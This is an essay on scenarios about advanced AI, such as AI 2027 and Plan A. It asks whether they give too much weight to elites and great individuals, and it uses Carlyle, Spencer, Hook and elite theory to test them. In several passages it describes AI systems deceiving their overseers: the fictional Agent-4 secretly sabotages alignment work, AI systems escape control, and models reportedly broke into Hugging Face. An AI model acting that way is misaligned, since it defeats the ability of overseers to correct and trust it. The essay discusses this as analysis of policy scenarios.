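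One of the scenario's writers also joined the LessWrong discussion. He said that *AI 2027* shows "an incompetent, bumbling government being captured and bowled over by corporate lobbyists and CEOs". This answers the charge that the scenario flatters the people in charge well, but it doesn't explain why so few other people affect the outcome. He had more sympathy for the complaint that life in the scenario stays too normal. He wrote that the arrival of superintelligence would probably be bizarre in ways the writers hadn't imagined and so couldn't include. A standpoint theorist would say much the same about anyone's blind spots. He wished that critics would write their own scenarios so that people could compare them with *AI 2027*.

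### When an insider's word is good evidence

Gyges accepts that people can be right for the wrong reasons. Where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true, and philosophers call the assumption that it does the genetic fallacy. Insiders may also be the best witnesses to who makes the decisions. Kokotajlo was working at OpenAI when its staff and Microsoft forced the board to take Altman back, and few outsiders could have described the balance of power there as well as he could.

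But a writer's background affects how much a reader can learn from their choice of characters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that insiders will decide the future of AI. A former company researcher might centre a scenario on insiders 90 percent of the time if they will decide it and 80 percent of the time if they won't, since that is the world he knows. If his scenario centres on insiders, it should raise the reader's estimate only to about 53 percent. A writer with no such ties might centre insiders 70 percent of the time if they will decide it and 20 percent if they won't, so the same choice by that writer should raise the estimate to about 78 percent.

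These invented numbers apply only to the choice of characters. If Kokotajlo gives reasons for thinking executives will decide, a reader can check those reasons without considering where he used to work.

### The view from Brussels

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, developed five futures that make a useful comparison. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) turns them into year-by-year stories with two endings each. The think tank varied how concentrated AI development is across the futures, so its writers did not have to assume throughout that a single company leads.

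In the future called the Plateau, investors have more influence than any politician. AI companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. A leading company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt in 2027 with a training run five times larger than any public model has had. FrontierAI's leaders make the same choice in both endings, which differ in whether the run succeeds. In the better ending, it produces only modest improvements. The chief executive mentions a possible "AI winter" in an interview, share prices fall and start-ups close, but people go on using cheap, ordinary AI tools.

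In the worse ending, the run succeeds. A rival called OmniAI then publishes a comparable model that anyone can download, with protections meant to stop people from retraining it for harmful purposes. Governments decline to intervene, partly because European states have come to rely on such models for public services. An independent group of researchers breaks the protections within months, and criminals use the altered model to attack shops, transport companies and local councils. Governments eventually ban the publication of large models, but nobody can recall the copies already online. OmniAI's managers make an important choice, but so do the researchers, the criminals and the officials who decline to act.

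Özcan and colleagues also give Europe a much larger role than *AI 2027* does. In their scenario, a company from one EU country has nearly caught up with the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025, which didn't happen. Later the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a supranational police force, and NATO expands its cyber defence centre. Writers in Brussels would plausibly think of these institutions first.

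The think tank's choice of conditions suggests the same. Its first list of 25 factors included the result of the 2024 American presidential election, but the think tank left this out of the core conditions because it thought the new administration would matter mainly by changing the conditions under which everyone else acts. It also left out what happens when a company reaches a danger level at which its own rules require it to pause. Both omissions concern choices that make up much of the plot of *AI 2027*.

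Elites are still present in these futures, however. In Big AI, another of the five, investors demand closed systems and a few American firms come to dominate. The online version of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* includes, in its summary of one ending, the question of what would happen if those firms became so powerful that even governments couldn't challenge them.

The Brussels group had contact with Kokotajlo's. Daan Juijn, one of its writers, is listed as a commenter on *AI 2027*. His colleagues also exchanged informal feedback with the AI Futures Project and met regularly with other scenario writers in a study group. This contact should have made the two groups' work more alike, so the differences in who makes the decisions in their scenarios are more informative than the similarities. But location isn't the only possible cause of those differences, because the Brussels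 writers also used a different method and wanted a range of futures rather than a best guess.

### An insider who expects a "hot mess"

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes several ways the transition to advanced AI could go badly, including terrorists misusing AI, AI systems escaping control, a small group seizing power, and authoritarian countries overtaking democracies. Barak, who stresses that the opinions are his own, guesses that if things do go badly, it will be a "hot mess", a combination of many problems with no single event or cause. He compares it to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict.

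His example starts with job losses that people blame on AI. Public opinion turns against the industry, fewer data centres get built, and computing power becomes scarce. AI companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, which increases inequality. Then a terrorist group uses AI in a serious attack, and the American government panics and stops new models from going on general sale. Only the companies' own researchers and the security services can now use the best systems. China begins a secret programme, each side fears the other, and eventually one of them thinks it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

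Some of this resembles what happened in the summer of 2026, when American officials restricted new models and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Barak's story still includes elites, since a government restricts the models and a leader would presumably order the first strike. But by then voters, companies and terrorists have all helped create the crisis, and it is hard to name one meeting that could have prevented it.

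Working at OpenAI did not lead Barak to write about decisive executives. He finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than Yudkowsky and Soares's story, partly because it takes place in believable company and national security institutions. But he considers it less likely than he once might have, because today's models usually fail by doing their task in the wrong way, not by secretly pursuing goals of their own. As long as that remains true, developers can use AI systems to monitor one another, and a company is less likely to face a dilemma like the one over Agent-4. He admits that this could change as models become more capable. Paul Christiano was also working at OpenAI in 2019 when he published a failure story without decisive individuals.

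Barak's job at OpenAI may show more clearly in his recommendations. He worries about measures that would reserve the best models for a few people, and he wants companies to keep releasing them to the public, which is also how OpenAI makes much of its money. He has a reason that doesn't depend on his employer, which is that restricted access would concentrate power, and he thinks a pause that countries could verify should be one of the options. Readers looking for an employer's influence should probably consider what a writer recommends as well as who makes the decisions in the story.

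Barak does share one belief with Kokotajlo's group. He writes that Congress and the courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch, and may therefore fail to check the executive. Their agreement is weak evidence for this, since Barak and Kokotajlo have both worked at OpenAI. They also draw different conclusions from the belief. In *AI 2027*, Congress is slow, so the decision is left to the committee, whereas Barak wants to give legislators, the press and ordinary citizens strong AI systems of their own so that they can keep up.

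## Are the scenarios cast for the people they are meant to persuade?

Barak's advice is mostly for companies and governments, and many scenario writers want to influence the same readers. A writer who wants officials to act has a reason to show them acting. A story in which the White House learns of a dangerous AI system a week after it has escaped may frighten a presidential adviser, but it gives her nothing to do. If the warning arrives a month before the escape and the President has to choose between two options, she can picture herself writing the memo. A writer with her in mind might make the scenario branch on the President's decision even if he thought investors or data centre owners mattered just as much.

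If scenarios are cast for the people they are meant to persuade, those written to persuade should give their intended readers bigger and better choices than those written only to predict. Kokotajlo's group published one scenario of each kind within 15 months, so we can compare them.

### A forecast, then a recommendation

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for predictive accuracy. In a footnote, they said that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to make the prediction come true. They emphatically denied doing this and said they hoped the events they described would not happen. But they did want to start a conversation about how to reach better futures.

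Some readers felt the forecast left them with nothing to do. In a question-and-answer session on Astral Codex Ten, one reader said most people they knew who took the scenario seriously had responded with "hopeless, inert despair", and asked what it would take for the team to call publicly for a pause. The team replied that it planned to write a "playbook" of recommendations for governments and AI companies.

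The recommendations came in *Plan A*, which Kokotajlo described to Lawfare as a vehicle for the group's policy proposals. This change of purpose led to a more favourable portrayal of the President, who chooses to race in *AI 2027* but proposes the treaty in *Plan A*.

The story also contains a flowchart that a campaign adviser could use in a meeting. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates debate several plans. Under Plan D, American companies race as fast as they can. Plan C slows them by a few months but keeps them ahead of China, whose companies Kokotajlo thinks are about six months behind. Plan B adds measures to slow China against its will, from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes. Plan S shuts AI development down, and Plan A, which the writers prefer, is a slowdown that both countries can verify. The writers don't say who wins the election,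 but the winner carries out the plan he or she argued for.

The persuasion explanation predicts this, but it accounts for only part of the cast. The President and his officials already made important decisions in the forecast. When the group turned to persuasion, it gave the President better judgement and took the biggest decisions away from company leaders, who are also among its readers.

Kokotajlo has since had doubts about another part of the cast. In *Plan A*, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, but nothing important happens until the deal with China. He told Lawfare that he might regret this, because serious domestic regulation would probably be easier to pass and would make a deal with China more likely. Adding that regulation to the scenario would give Congress a much bigger role. His reason was realism, and he did not mention how Congress would receive the scenario.

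### Who the writers want to reach

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog asked who the group was talking to, and whether it expected people to submit their policy proposals to "hypothetical meetings in hypothetical halls of power". Kokotajlo replied that the first priority was to be correct, the second was to explain the ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience, and targeting specific powerful groups was "maybe third priority". Another commenter thought this didn't fit the urgency of the forecast, and suggested starting an advocacy group and asking followers to call their members of Congress. Kokotajlo answered that his skill was thinking about the future, and that other people would do advocacy better.

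He similarly said in Semafor's *View* that the goal of *Plan A* was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into a compelling plan.

However, the group clearly cared what Washington thought. It shared *Plan A* with Axios before anyone else. According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, it also moved material about space from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement, because it worried that descriptions of auctions for galaxies would put off "fancy Washington policymakers". Somebody also warned Alexander not to use the term "UBI" (universal basic income), so he calls the payments a citizen's dividend. He isn't listed as an author, partly so that he could discuss the plan freely without bringing it as much bad publicity.

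These changes affected wording and presentation. The persuasion explanation would have stronger support if an early draft had given someone else a decision that the writers later gave to the President, but nobody on the team has described such a draft.

The group may be writing for a president who isn't ready to listen yet. Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and hopes ideas like Plan A will already be part of the public debate by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian news report drawing on the *Washington Post*. Alexander gives the same reason for publishing Plan A, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

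Some readers doubt that officials read these scenarios. One was confused about who *Plan A* was for, saying that politicians don't know or care what "acausal trade" is (a speculative idea about cooperation between agents who cannot communicate). Another guessed that politicians' staff read it, and that writing it makes officials more likely to ask the writers for advice.

The second reader seems to be right about at least some officials. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reproduces Kokotajlo's warning to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that if companies automate AI research, people will be like the board of directors of a company whose staff are all AI systems. He guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance of this automation by the end of 2028. *AI 2027* dismisses Congress as too slow to stop OpenBrain. Writers who chose their characters to please the people they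 hoped to brief would have given Congress a more favourable role.

### What the Vice President took from *AI 2027*

The best-known reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance. He told the columnist Ross Douthat on the podcast *Interesting Times* in May 2025 that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest of Douthat's. Judging by RealClearReligion's summary, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), the interview was mainly about deportations, tariffs and Vance's religion. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might not pause too, and that Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

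Gyges, the critic who compared *AI 2027* to an OpenAI investor pitch, considers the vice president's interview a complete failure. Gyges argues that if the writers wanted the White House to take a pause seriously, they shouldn't have spent most of the story on an arms race with China, because policymakers who have to choose between a pause and beating China will reject the pause "100 times out of 100". Another commenter thought the interview was a big success. American officials had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so this commenter found it remarkable that the vice president didn't immediately dismiss a pause.

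The second view seems fairer, because Vance would probably have raised China even if he had never read the scenario. But we don't know what he would have said about a pause without reading it, so the interview is weak evidence that the scenario had any effect.

The interview shows a problem with giving a powerful reader a choice in the story, which is that the reader may agree with the characters who choose wrongly. A character in *AI 2027* has Vance's job, and Vance raised much the same concern as the characters who want to keep using Agent-4.

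### Earlier stories that reached powerful people

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear war that destroys Lawrence, Kansas, when ABC broadcast it in November 1983. President Reagan had seen it at Camp David in October, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He also wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war, so he found support in the film for a policy he already had. The director, Nicholas Meyer, later said he had hoped the film would cost Reagan the next election, but Reagan won 49 states.

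People sometimes credit the film with the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. It may have helped, but Reagan had already said in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. A military briefing on America's nuclear war plans in the autumn of 1983 also sobered him.

*WarGames*, released in June 1983, is about a teenager who breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan watched it and, a few days later, asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months after asking, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

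The film got the President's attention but didn't determine his response. Specialists had been warning about the problem since the 1960s, and the directive gave a leading role to the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications. The film had therefore helped a secretive agency gain power. Members of Congress objected to the agency's power over civilian computers, and about three years later, in 1987, they took some of it back by passing the Computer Security Act, which gave responsibility for the government's unclassified systems to a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards.

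The oil company Shell used scenarios more deliberately. Pierre Wack, who led the work in the early 1970s, found that managers who were shown a range of possible futures still assumed that oil would stay cheap and plentiful. So he wrote scenarios showing that business as usual would require several unlikely things to happen at once. When Arab producers cut their output in October 1973, Shell's senior managers had already considered a crisis of that kind. But Wack admitted in his 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles that the scenarios had interested much of the company without changing what it did until the crisis came.

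The writers in these three cases did not give the decisive choice to the reader they influenced. *The Day After* follows a doctor, a farming family, students and an airman, and the President is only a voice on the radio. In Shell's scenarios, the governments of the oil-producing countries made the important choices, and Shell's managers had to respond. These are famous successes, and the many stories that had no effect are mostly forgotten, so the cases don't show that putting officials at the centre is useless. But they do show that a writer can influence a president without making one the central character.

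### Could a warning encourage the race?

The sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. If enough depositors believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A race between governments can work the same way. Suppose the American and Chinese governments would each pause if they thought the other was at least 60 percent likely to do so. If both estimates started at 65 percent, both governments would pause. If a popular story about an unstoppable race lowered both estimates to 55 percent, neither would, and each could point to the other as proof that the story was right.

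Gyges makes a related complaint about *AI 2027*. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, and only the American AI has a chance of being aligned, so an official could conclude that safety and American victory are the same goal. A commenter defending the scenario replied that the leading AI's alignment matters more than which country builds it. That's true of the plot, but a busy official could miss it.

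The story could also encourage someone to concentrate power. Humanity survives only in the ending where OpenBrain gets most of its rivals' computing power, and an ambitious executive might treat that as a plan to follow. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend that ending, and they warn in their appendices about where it could lead.

*Plan A* gives a fuller answer. In it, the two governments make companies publish how they train their AI systems and help dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that several leading companies in one country would still be "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalise them all. He also wants Congress and the Supreme Court to be able to see what a president's AI systems are doing. He says racing to superintelligence would be a power grab even if the systems obeyed their owners perfectly.

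I think the writers are right that they didn't start the race. American officials worried about China before *AI 2027* came out, and the companies openly say they want to build superintelligence.

*Plan A* depends on the same effect in the other direction, since a treaty becomes more likely if each government expects the other to accept one. The writers avoided this kind of influence in *AI 2027*, but the AI Futures Project calls *Plan A* "plausible enough to aim for". The Semafor columnist compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics, self-interest and greed. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

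## Do the scenarios assume that great individuals make history?

A scenario can put leaders at the centre because they are exceptional people (great-man theory) or because they hold the top positions (elite theory). *Plan A* begins with a president who makes one very good decision. A sceptical reader might conclude that its writers believe in heroes, but the president could also be central because of the office. Writers have argued about both theories for well over a century, and their arguments help to show which of them, if either, a scenario relies on.

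### Lightning and gunpowder

The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle wrote in *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*, lectures he gave in 1840 and published in 1841, that the history of the world was the biography of great men. He knew the objection that a hero is only a "creature of the Time", and replied that many ages had called for a great man and gone to ruin because none came. He compared an ordinary age to dry fuel and the great man to the lightning that ignites it, and thought his critics mistook the fuel for the cause of the fire.

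Most of Carlyle's heroes did not rule anything. Kings are the last of his six classes of hero, after gods, prophets, poets, priests and men of letters, and his examples include Dante and Samuel Johnson as well as Napoleon. He compared people of high rank to banknotes, which should represent gold but are sometimes forged. On his view, a chief executive or a president isn't a great man just because he holds the office.

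Herbert Spencer, an English philosopher, attacked the great man theory in *The Study of Sociology* (1873). He argued that great men, unless they are miracles, have natural causes, and that before a great man can remake his society, "his society must make him". Part of his case is a racist claim that some peoples could never produce a Newton or a Beethoven. The rest doesn't need this claim, because it concerns what a gifted person has to work with. James Watt could not have built a steam engine in a tribe without iron, and the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke could not have won his campaigns without a nation of some forty million people to supply strong and obedient soldiers. Spencer compared people who admire great men to someone who marvels at the grain of powder that fires a cannon and ignores the charge, the shell and the cannon.

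Spencer conceded that a capable leader was all-important in early societies that did little except fight, but he thought this became less true as societies grew larger and more complex.

Carlyle and Spencer agreed more than their tone suggests. Both pictured the great individual as a small spark that releases a large store of energy, but they disagreed about how rare such people are. The rarer they are, the more removing one changes history, because a replacement is less likely to come along soon.

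### The boy and the sparrow

The American philosopher William James, in *Great Men and their Environment* (1880), answered Spencer with a story about a boy who kills a sparrow with a stone. The boy might not have been standing there if the Milky Way or the American constitution had been different, but anyone who wants to protect sparrows should deal with the boy. James gave a similar example of a man who slips on an icy doorstep and dies. Someone who looks for the cause in the whole history of the universe will forget to put ashes on the step, and somebody else will fall.

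This is a good defence of a scenario that concentrates on ten committee members, because a reader can try to influence ten people but can do little about the history of capitalism. However, James recommended paying attention to causes one can act on, and these differ between readers. Most readers will never meet the head of an AI company, but they can write to their representative in Congress, so following his advice would mean giving Congress a bigger part.

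James also borrowed an argument from Darwin, who explained why some variations survive but did not try to explain why they arise. James said that society likewise selects great men but does not produce them. He argued that if Shakespeare had died in infancy, nobody else in Stratford would necessarily have been born to replace him. He accepted that Cromwell and Napoleon needed their revolutions. Among those who shape history, he also included people whose "accidental position of authority" was critical, so someone could matter without being a genius.

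In *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), the Marxist Georgi Plekhanov argued that individuals could change the particular features of events but not their general direction. He thought that if a bullet had killed Napoleon early in his career, the French politicians who wanted a general to restore order would have found another one. People overlook the possible substitutes because Napoleon's success prevented them from showing what they could do. For Plekhanov, a great man is someone whose qualities best equip him to serve the needs of his time. Workers World's *Lenin* (1989), a tribute in a communist newspaper, quotes this passage as an almost perfect description of Lenin. The philosopher W. H. Shaw, in *Plekhanov on the role of the individual in history* (1988), found Plekhanov's discussion of free will unsatisfactory but thought he had more insight into how much of history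 individuals explain.

Leo Tolstoy, in *War and Peace* (1869), went further and argued that commands mostly follow events. When several men haul a log, each has an opinion about where it should go. Wherever it ends up, one of them will have suggested something close to that, and people will then say that he gave the order. Tolstoy also compared leaders to the wave in front of a ship, which seems to passengers to lead the ship although the ship is pushing it. He noticed that historians who credit rulers disagree about which one, since one says Napoleon caused an event and another says Alexander did. He thought that other historians credit ideas because they are learned men and like to think that learned men move the world, and that soldiers and traders would say the same of themselves if they wrote history.

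Tolstoy's log is a poor model of some decisions. When OpenAI's managers paused training in 2026, their staff stopped work because of the order, and it would be odd to say that the order just matched what they were already doing. But Tolstoy was right that we still need to explain why millions of people go along with a ruler's words.

AI could make that explanation unnecessary. In their appendix on power grabs, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a leader whose AI systems design and pilot his army and never refuse an order. Moltke needed forty million Prussians and other Germans behind him, but this leader would need far fewer. If the writers are right about the technology, Spencer's concession about early warlike societies could apply again, in a society far more complex than his own. The leader would still depend on chip factories and power stations, and on the people who run them until machines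 could do that work.

### Two ways to matter

In *The Hero in History* (1943), the philosopher Sidney Hook distinguished two kinds of influential people. An *eventful* person's action greatly changes the course of later events. An *event-making* person has the same effect, but through outstanding intelligence, will or character rather than an accident of position. Hook's example of an eventful person was the Dutch boy in the story who saves his town by putting his finger in a leaking dike, which almost any passing boy could have done.

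Hook's main example of an event-making person was Lenin, without whom, he argued, there would have been no October Revolution. The newspaper had used Lenin to illustrate Plekhanov's view, and Hook, an ex-Marxist philosopher, used him to refute it. Hook said that event-making people help create the fork in the road, then improve the chances of the path they choose. He thought a democracy should always be on its guard against them.

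### Power that comes with the job

Elite theory can explain why a few people rule without assuming that they are great individuals. Gaetano Mosca, an Italian political scientist, argued in *The Ruling Class* (1896) that every society contains a minority that rules and a majority that obeys. He thought the minority wins because it is organised, since a hundred people acting together can defeat a thousand who don't by dealing with them one at a time. Vilfredo Pareto thought that elites decay and new ones replace them, but that the masses never take over. Robert Michels studied the German Social Democrats, a difficult case for the theory because the party believed in equality. In *Political Parties* (1911), he argued that a mass party needs full-time officials, who come to control its money, newspapers and expertise and are then very hard for ordinary members to remove.

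The American sociologist C. Wright Mills described a group closer to the cast of *AI 2027* in *The Power Elite* (1956). He put three groups at the top of American society: the heads of the biggest corporations, the President and his circle, and the senior military commanders. They had similar backgrounds and moved between one another's institutions. Mills put Congress on a middle level, where competing interests often produced stalemate, and thought the public was turning into a mass that had little say in the largest decisions. Mosca and Michels considered rule by a minority unavoidable, but Mills thought the American version was fairly recent and wanted its members to answer for what they did.

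Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, replied in 1958 that nobody had properly tested the claim. He argued that to show that an elite rules, a researcher must identify a definite group, find a fair sample of important decisions in which the group wanted something that others opposed, and show that the group regularly got its way. A group with enough resources to win may still fail to do so because its members disagree. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, and found that mostly different people influenced each. Pluralists like Dahl think that power in a democracy is spread unequally among many groups, none of which wins everywhere. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that his method missed the power to keep an issue from reaching a decision. The early secrecy around Agent-4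 is an example, since voters can't contest the use of a system they have never heard of.

Dahl's test gives a mixed result for real AI companies. OpenAI's board lost to its staff and Microsoft in 2023, and in 2026 officials held back models that companies wanted to release. In both cases insiders defeated other insiders, which suggests that outsiders seldom take part but doesn't show that a united group rules. Showing that would require a series of cases in which the public clearly wanted something, the companies and the White House both opposed it, and the public lost.

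### Which theory fits which scenario

*AI 2027* does not portray its human decision-makers as Carlyle's heroes. The writers say almost nothing about the committee members' talents, and none of the members has a brilliant idea. The lack of names is weak evidence, because Kokotajlo and colleagues made up the company too. The members' roles are better evidence, since their power comes from running OpenBrain or holding government office, and they face a Chinese rival two months behind them.

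China's General Secretary is the main leader whose personal preferences affect the plot. He has long dreamed of strengthening manufacturing and distrusts software companies, so China makes its big push on AI only in mid-2026, when hawks in his party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race. Competition leads him to adopt the policy despite his preferences, which only delay it.

Elite theory doesn't explain the ending. If the job determined the choice, the same ten people would vote the same way in both endings, and they don't. The vote fits Hook's idea of the eventful person better. The two members who change their minds in the slowdown ending are like the boy at the dike, who happens to be there when a small act has an enormous effect. Voting as they do takes no unusual gifts, and a different pair of ordinary people might have voted the other way.

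Plekhanov's division between the general direction of history and its particular features also fails in these scenarios. Another general might have done roughly what Napoleon did, and a Marxist could treat the differences as details. But human extinction can't be treated as a detail of a larger trend, so even a small chance that a replacement would vote differently matters a great deal.

Agent-4, an AI, is the character in *AI 2027* who best fits Hook's description of an event-making person. It has exceptional intelligence and a consistent aim, and it designs its successor to serve that aim. It helps create the fork in the road by secretly doing its alignment work badly, then improves the odds of the path it prefers.

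Other scenarios depend less on particular individuals. The takeover by the government in Aschenbrenner's scenario doesn't depend on who is president, so it is a claim about institutions. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the same disaster would have happened whichever company built the system. The Centre for Future Generations didn't treat the 2024 American election as one of its core conditions.

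*AI 2027* attributes technical progress to larger data centres and to AI that speeds up research, and no brilliant human scientist changes the course of the story. If the scenario rested on a theory that individuals or elites always decide events, it would be expected to explain technical progress in the same way. It also doesn't use examples of past elites to defend the committee's importance. The committee's power follows from the prediction that AI will advance too fast for slower institutions. This claim is about one period, so a person could accept it and still agree with Tolstoy that great men did not decide the events of 1812.

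### Can a plan assume a wise president?

*Plan A* is closer to the great-man view. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the story gives America "some extra foresight and determination". Its president sounds like the leader Carlyle thought could save any age, with the wisdom to see what the time requires and the courage to lead people there. Several alarming incidents have already convinced the government that it is losing control, so a less gifted president might also have acted, but the story depends on this one choosing well.

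No single president could finish the job, however. The president who wins the 2028 election must leave office by January 2037, and in *Plan A* people hand over the final say on nuclear weapons around 2040, so at least one successor has to keep the agreement. Alexander mentions the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. One American president made that deal and the next abandoned it. Presidents clearly mattered there, but a deal that lasts ten years or more needs voters, officials and legislators who will keep to it after the president who made it has left office.

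The newsletter writer Dave Friedman makes this objection in detail in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on. America is not a "unitary executive machine", since private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Friedman thinks *Plan A* gives each country the other's strengths, so that America can suddenly command its industry as China does, and China becomes as open to auditors as America.

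He also doubts that the bargain would hold together. To attract China, *Plan A* offers it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Chinese leaders might also understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which matter to the chip supply, would want something in return for cooperating, but Alexander treats other countries' consent as a courtesy.

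According to Friedman, the individual authors put the chance of *Plan A* happening at 3 to 15 percent, and their analysis suggests that the deal, once made, would have about a 48 percent chance of failing or being badly weakened in its first decade. Together, those figures give a chance of about 2 to 8 percent that the agreement is made and stays largely intact for ten years.

The writers have a reasonable answer to part of this. The AI Futures Project calls *Plan A* "a recommendation, not a prediction", and a recommendation describes what happens if people follow it. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking isn't predicting that he will. Alexander presents the plan as a minimum standard, so that when a politician offers a different policy, voters should ask whether it would turn out at least as well. On this view, a low probability of success is a reason to campaign for the plan, and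 a critic who dislikes it should propose something better.

But the group claims more for the method than this. In *Plan A*, the group's equilibrium test requires China to act in its own interests, but the test isn't applied to America. The story can therefore test whether China might accept an offer and what inspectors would need, but not whether an American government would make the offer, which is what most critics doubt. The reader of the AI Futures Project's blog who expected the government to seize the AI companies asked only that the writers list their political assumptions. He accepted that American politics can produce drastic measures, since the country once banned alcohol.

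Philosophers have argued about a similar problem. In a 1986 paper, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. He is the best person to review it, but if he accepts, he will never write the review. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate one. Some philosophers say that he ought to accept, because he could accept and then write the review, but Jackson and Pargetter say that he ought to decline, because he wouldn't write it.

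*Plan A* may be good advice for a country that would keep the agreement until 2040. If the country would sign the agreement but leave after four years, the value of the advice depends on the effects of leaving. If Friedman is right about the concessions, the race would restart with a smaller American lead and less trust on both sides. But each government would know more about where the other's chips were, which could make the next agreement easier.

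One commenter on Astral Codex Ten wondered who could put such a deal together, and compared it to Nixon's opening to China, which people often say only a president with his anti-communist record could have managed. If so, a hawk might succeed where a wiser person would fail, because nobody could accuse him of weakness. That success would make him eventful in Hook's sense, but it wouldn't make him great.

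Friedman would rather start with small steps, such as crisis hotlines, notifications about large data centres and inspections of a limited number of sites, backed by laws that could survive a change of president. Each side could reverse its concessions if the other cheated. Whether this is better than *Plan A* depends mostly on how fast AI improves. Alexander fears that the world could go from nearly normal to controlled by a superintelligence within a year or two, which even a competent government would struggle to handle. Over ten or fifteen years, modest agreements might achieve much of the same without requiring an unusually wise president.

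## How much difference does one decision-maker make?

*Plan A* depends on a president who chooses well, and *AI 2027* has two endings because two committee members change their minds. In both stories, one or two people can change what happens to everybody. This assumption is hard to check, because an outcome settled by one person's act might have happened without it.

### Settling an outcome and changing it

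A person is proximately pivotal when her act immediately settles the outcome. Her counterfactual pivotality is how much the outcome would have differed if she had acted otherwise or someone else had been in her place. Suppose a company decides to release an AI system and an engineer types the command. If she refused, a colleague would type it a minute later, so she is proximately pivotal but her counterfactual pivotality is close to zero. The leaker in *AI 2027* is not proximately pivotal, because the leak doesn't settle the outcome by itself, but may have high counterfactual pivotality, because the vote to slow down might have failed without the leak.

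People often confuse what would have happened if the same person had chosen otherwise with what would have happened if someone else had held the post. Political psychologists discuss these questions as action dispensability and actor dispensability, respectively.

A decision-maker's choice can matter a great deal even when it hardly matters who makes it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive proposes to keep Agent-4 running with extra safety training. If he had backed the safety team instead, the committee would probably have voted to stop. But if he had resigned in August and the board had promoted his deputy, the deputy would have faced the same Chinese rival two months behind and the same inconclusive evidence, and might well have made the same proposal.

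How a successor behaves also depends on who picks them. In October the White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, and that person might have acted quite differently from the deputy.

People also confuse two questions when they argue about history. One is about a leader's choice, such as whether Truman could have held back the atomic bomb. The other is about who holds the office, such as whether another president would have used it. Great-man theory and elite theory disagree mainly about the second question.

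### Ten members and six votes

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't state how many members the Oversight Committee has when it votes on Agent-4, or how many votes a proposal needs to pass. The 6–4 result implies ten members if everybody voted. If the committee has ten members and needs six votes to keep using Agent-4, a tie would stop it.

In the race ending, six members vote to continue. On these assumptions, any one of them could have stopped Agent-4 by switching sides, although the two endings differ by two votes.

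A member's influence is harder to measure before the vote, when she doesn't know what the others will do. Her vote decides the result only if exactly five of the other nine members vote to continue. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, and they decide independently, the nine votes can fall in 512 equally likely ways, and 126 of these have exactly five votes to continue. Her chance of deciding the result is therefore 126/512, or about 25 percent.

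If fear of China makes each member 90 percent likely to vote to continue, the chance that exactly five of the other nine do so is 126 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.7 percent. With the same ten people and the same rule, each member now has about a thirtieth of the influence they had before.

The table shows how these numbers change under other assumptions. In the third row, a tie lets Agent-4 keep running. In the fourth, the direction of the pressure is unknown, so half the time each member is 90 percent likely to vote to continue, and the other half 10 percent likely.

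| Voting rule | Each member's chance of voting to continue | Chance that the committee continues | Chance that one member's vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six votes needed to continue | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| Six votes needed to continue | 90% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Six votes needed to stop | 90% | 99.99% | 0.08% |
| Six votes needed to continue | 90% or 10%, equally likely | 50% | 0.4% |
| All ten votes needed to continue | 90% | 35% | 39% |

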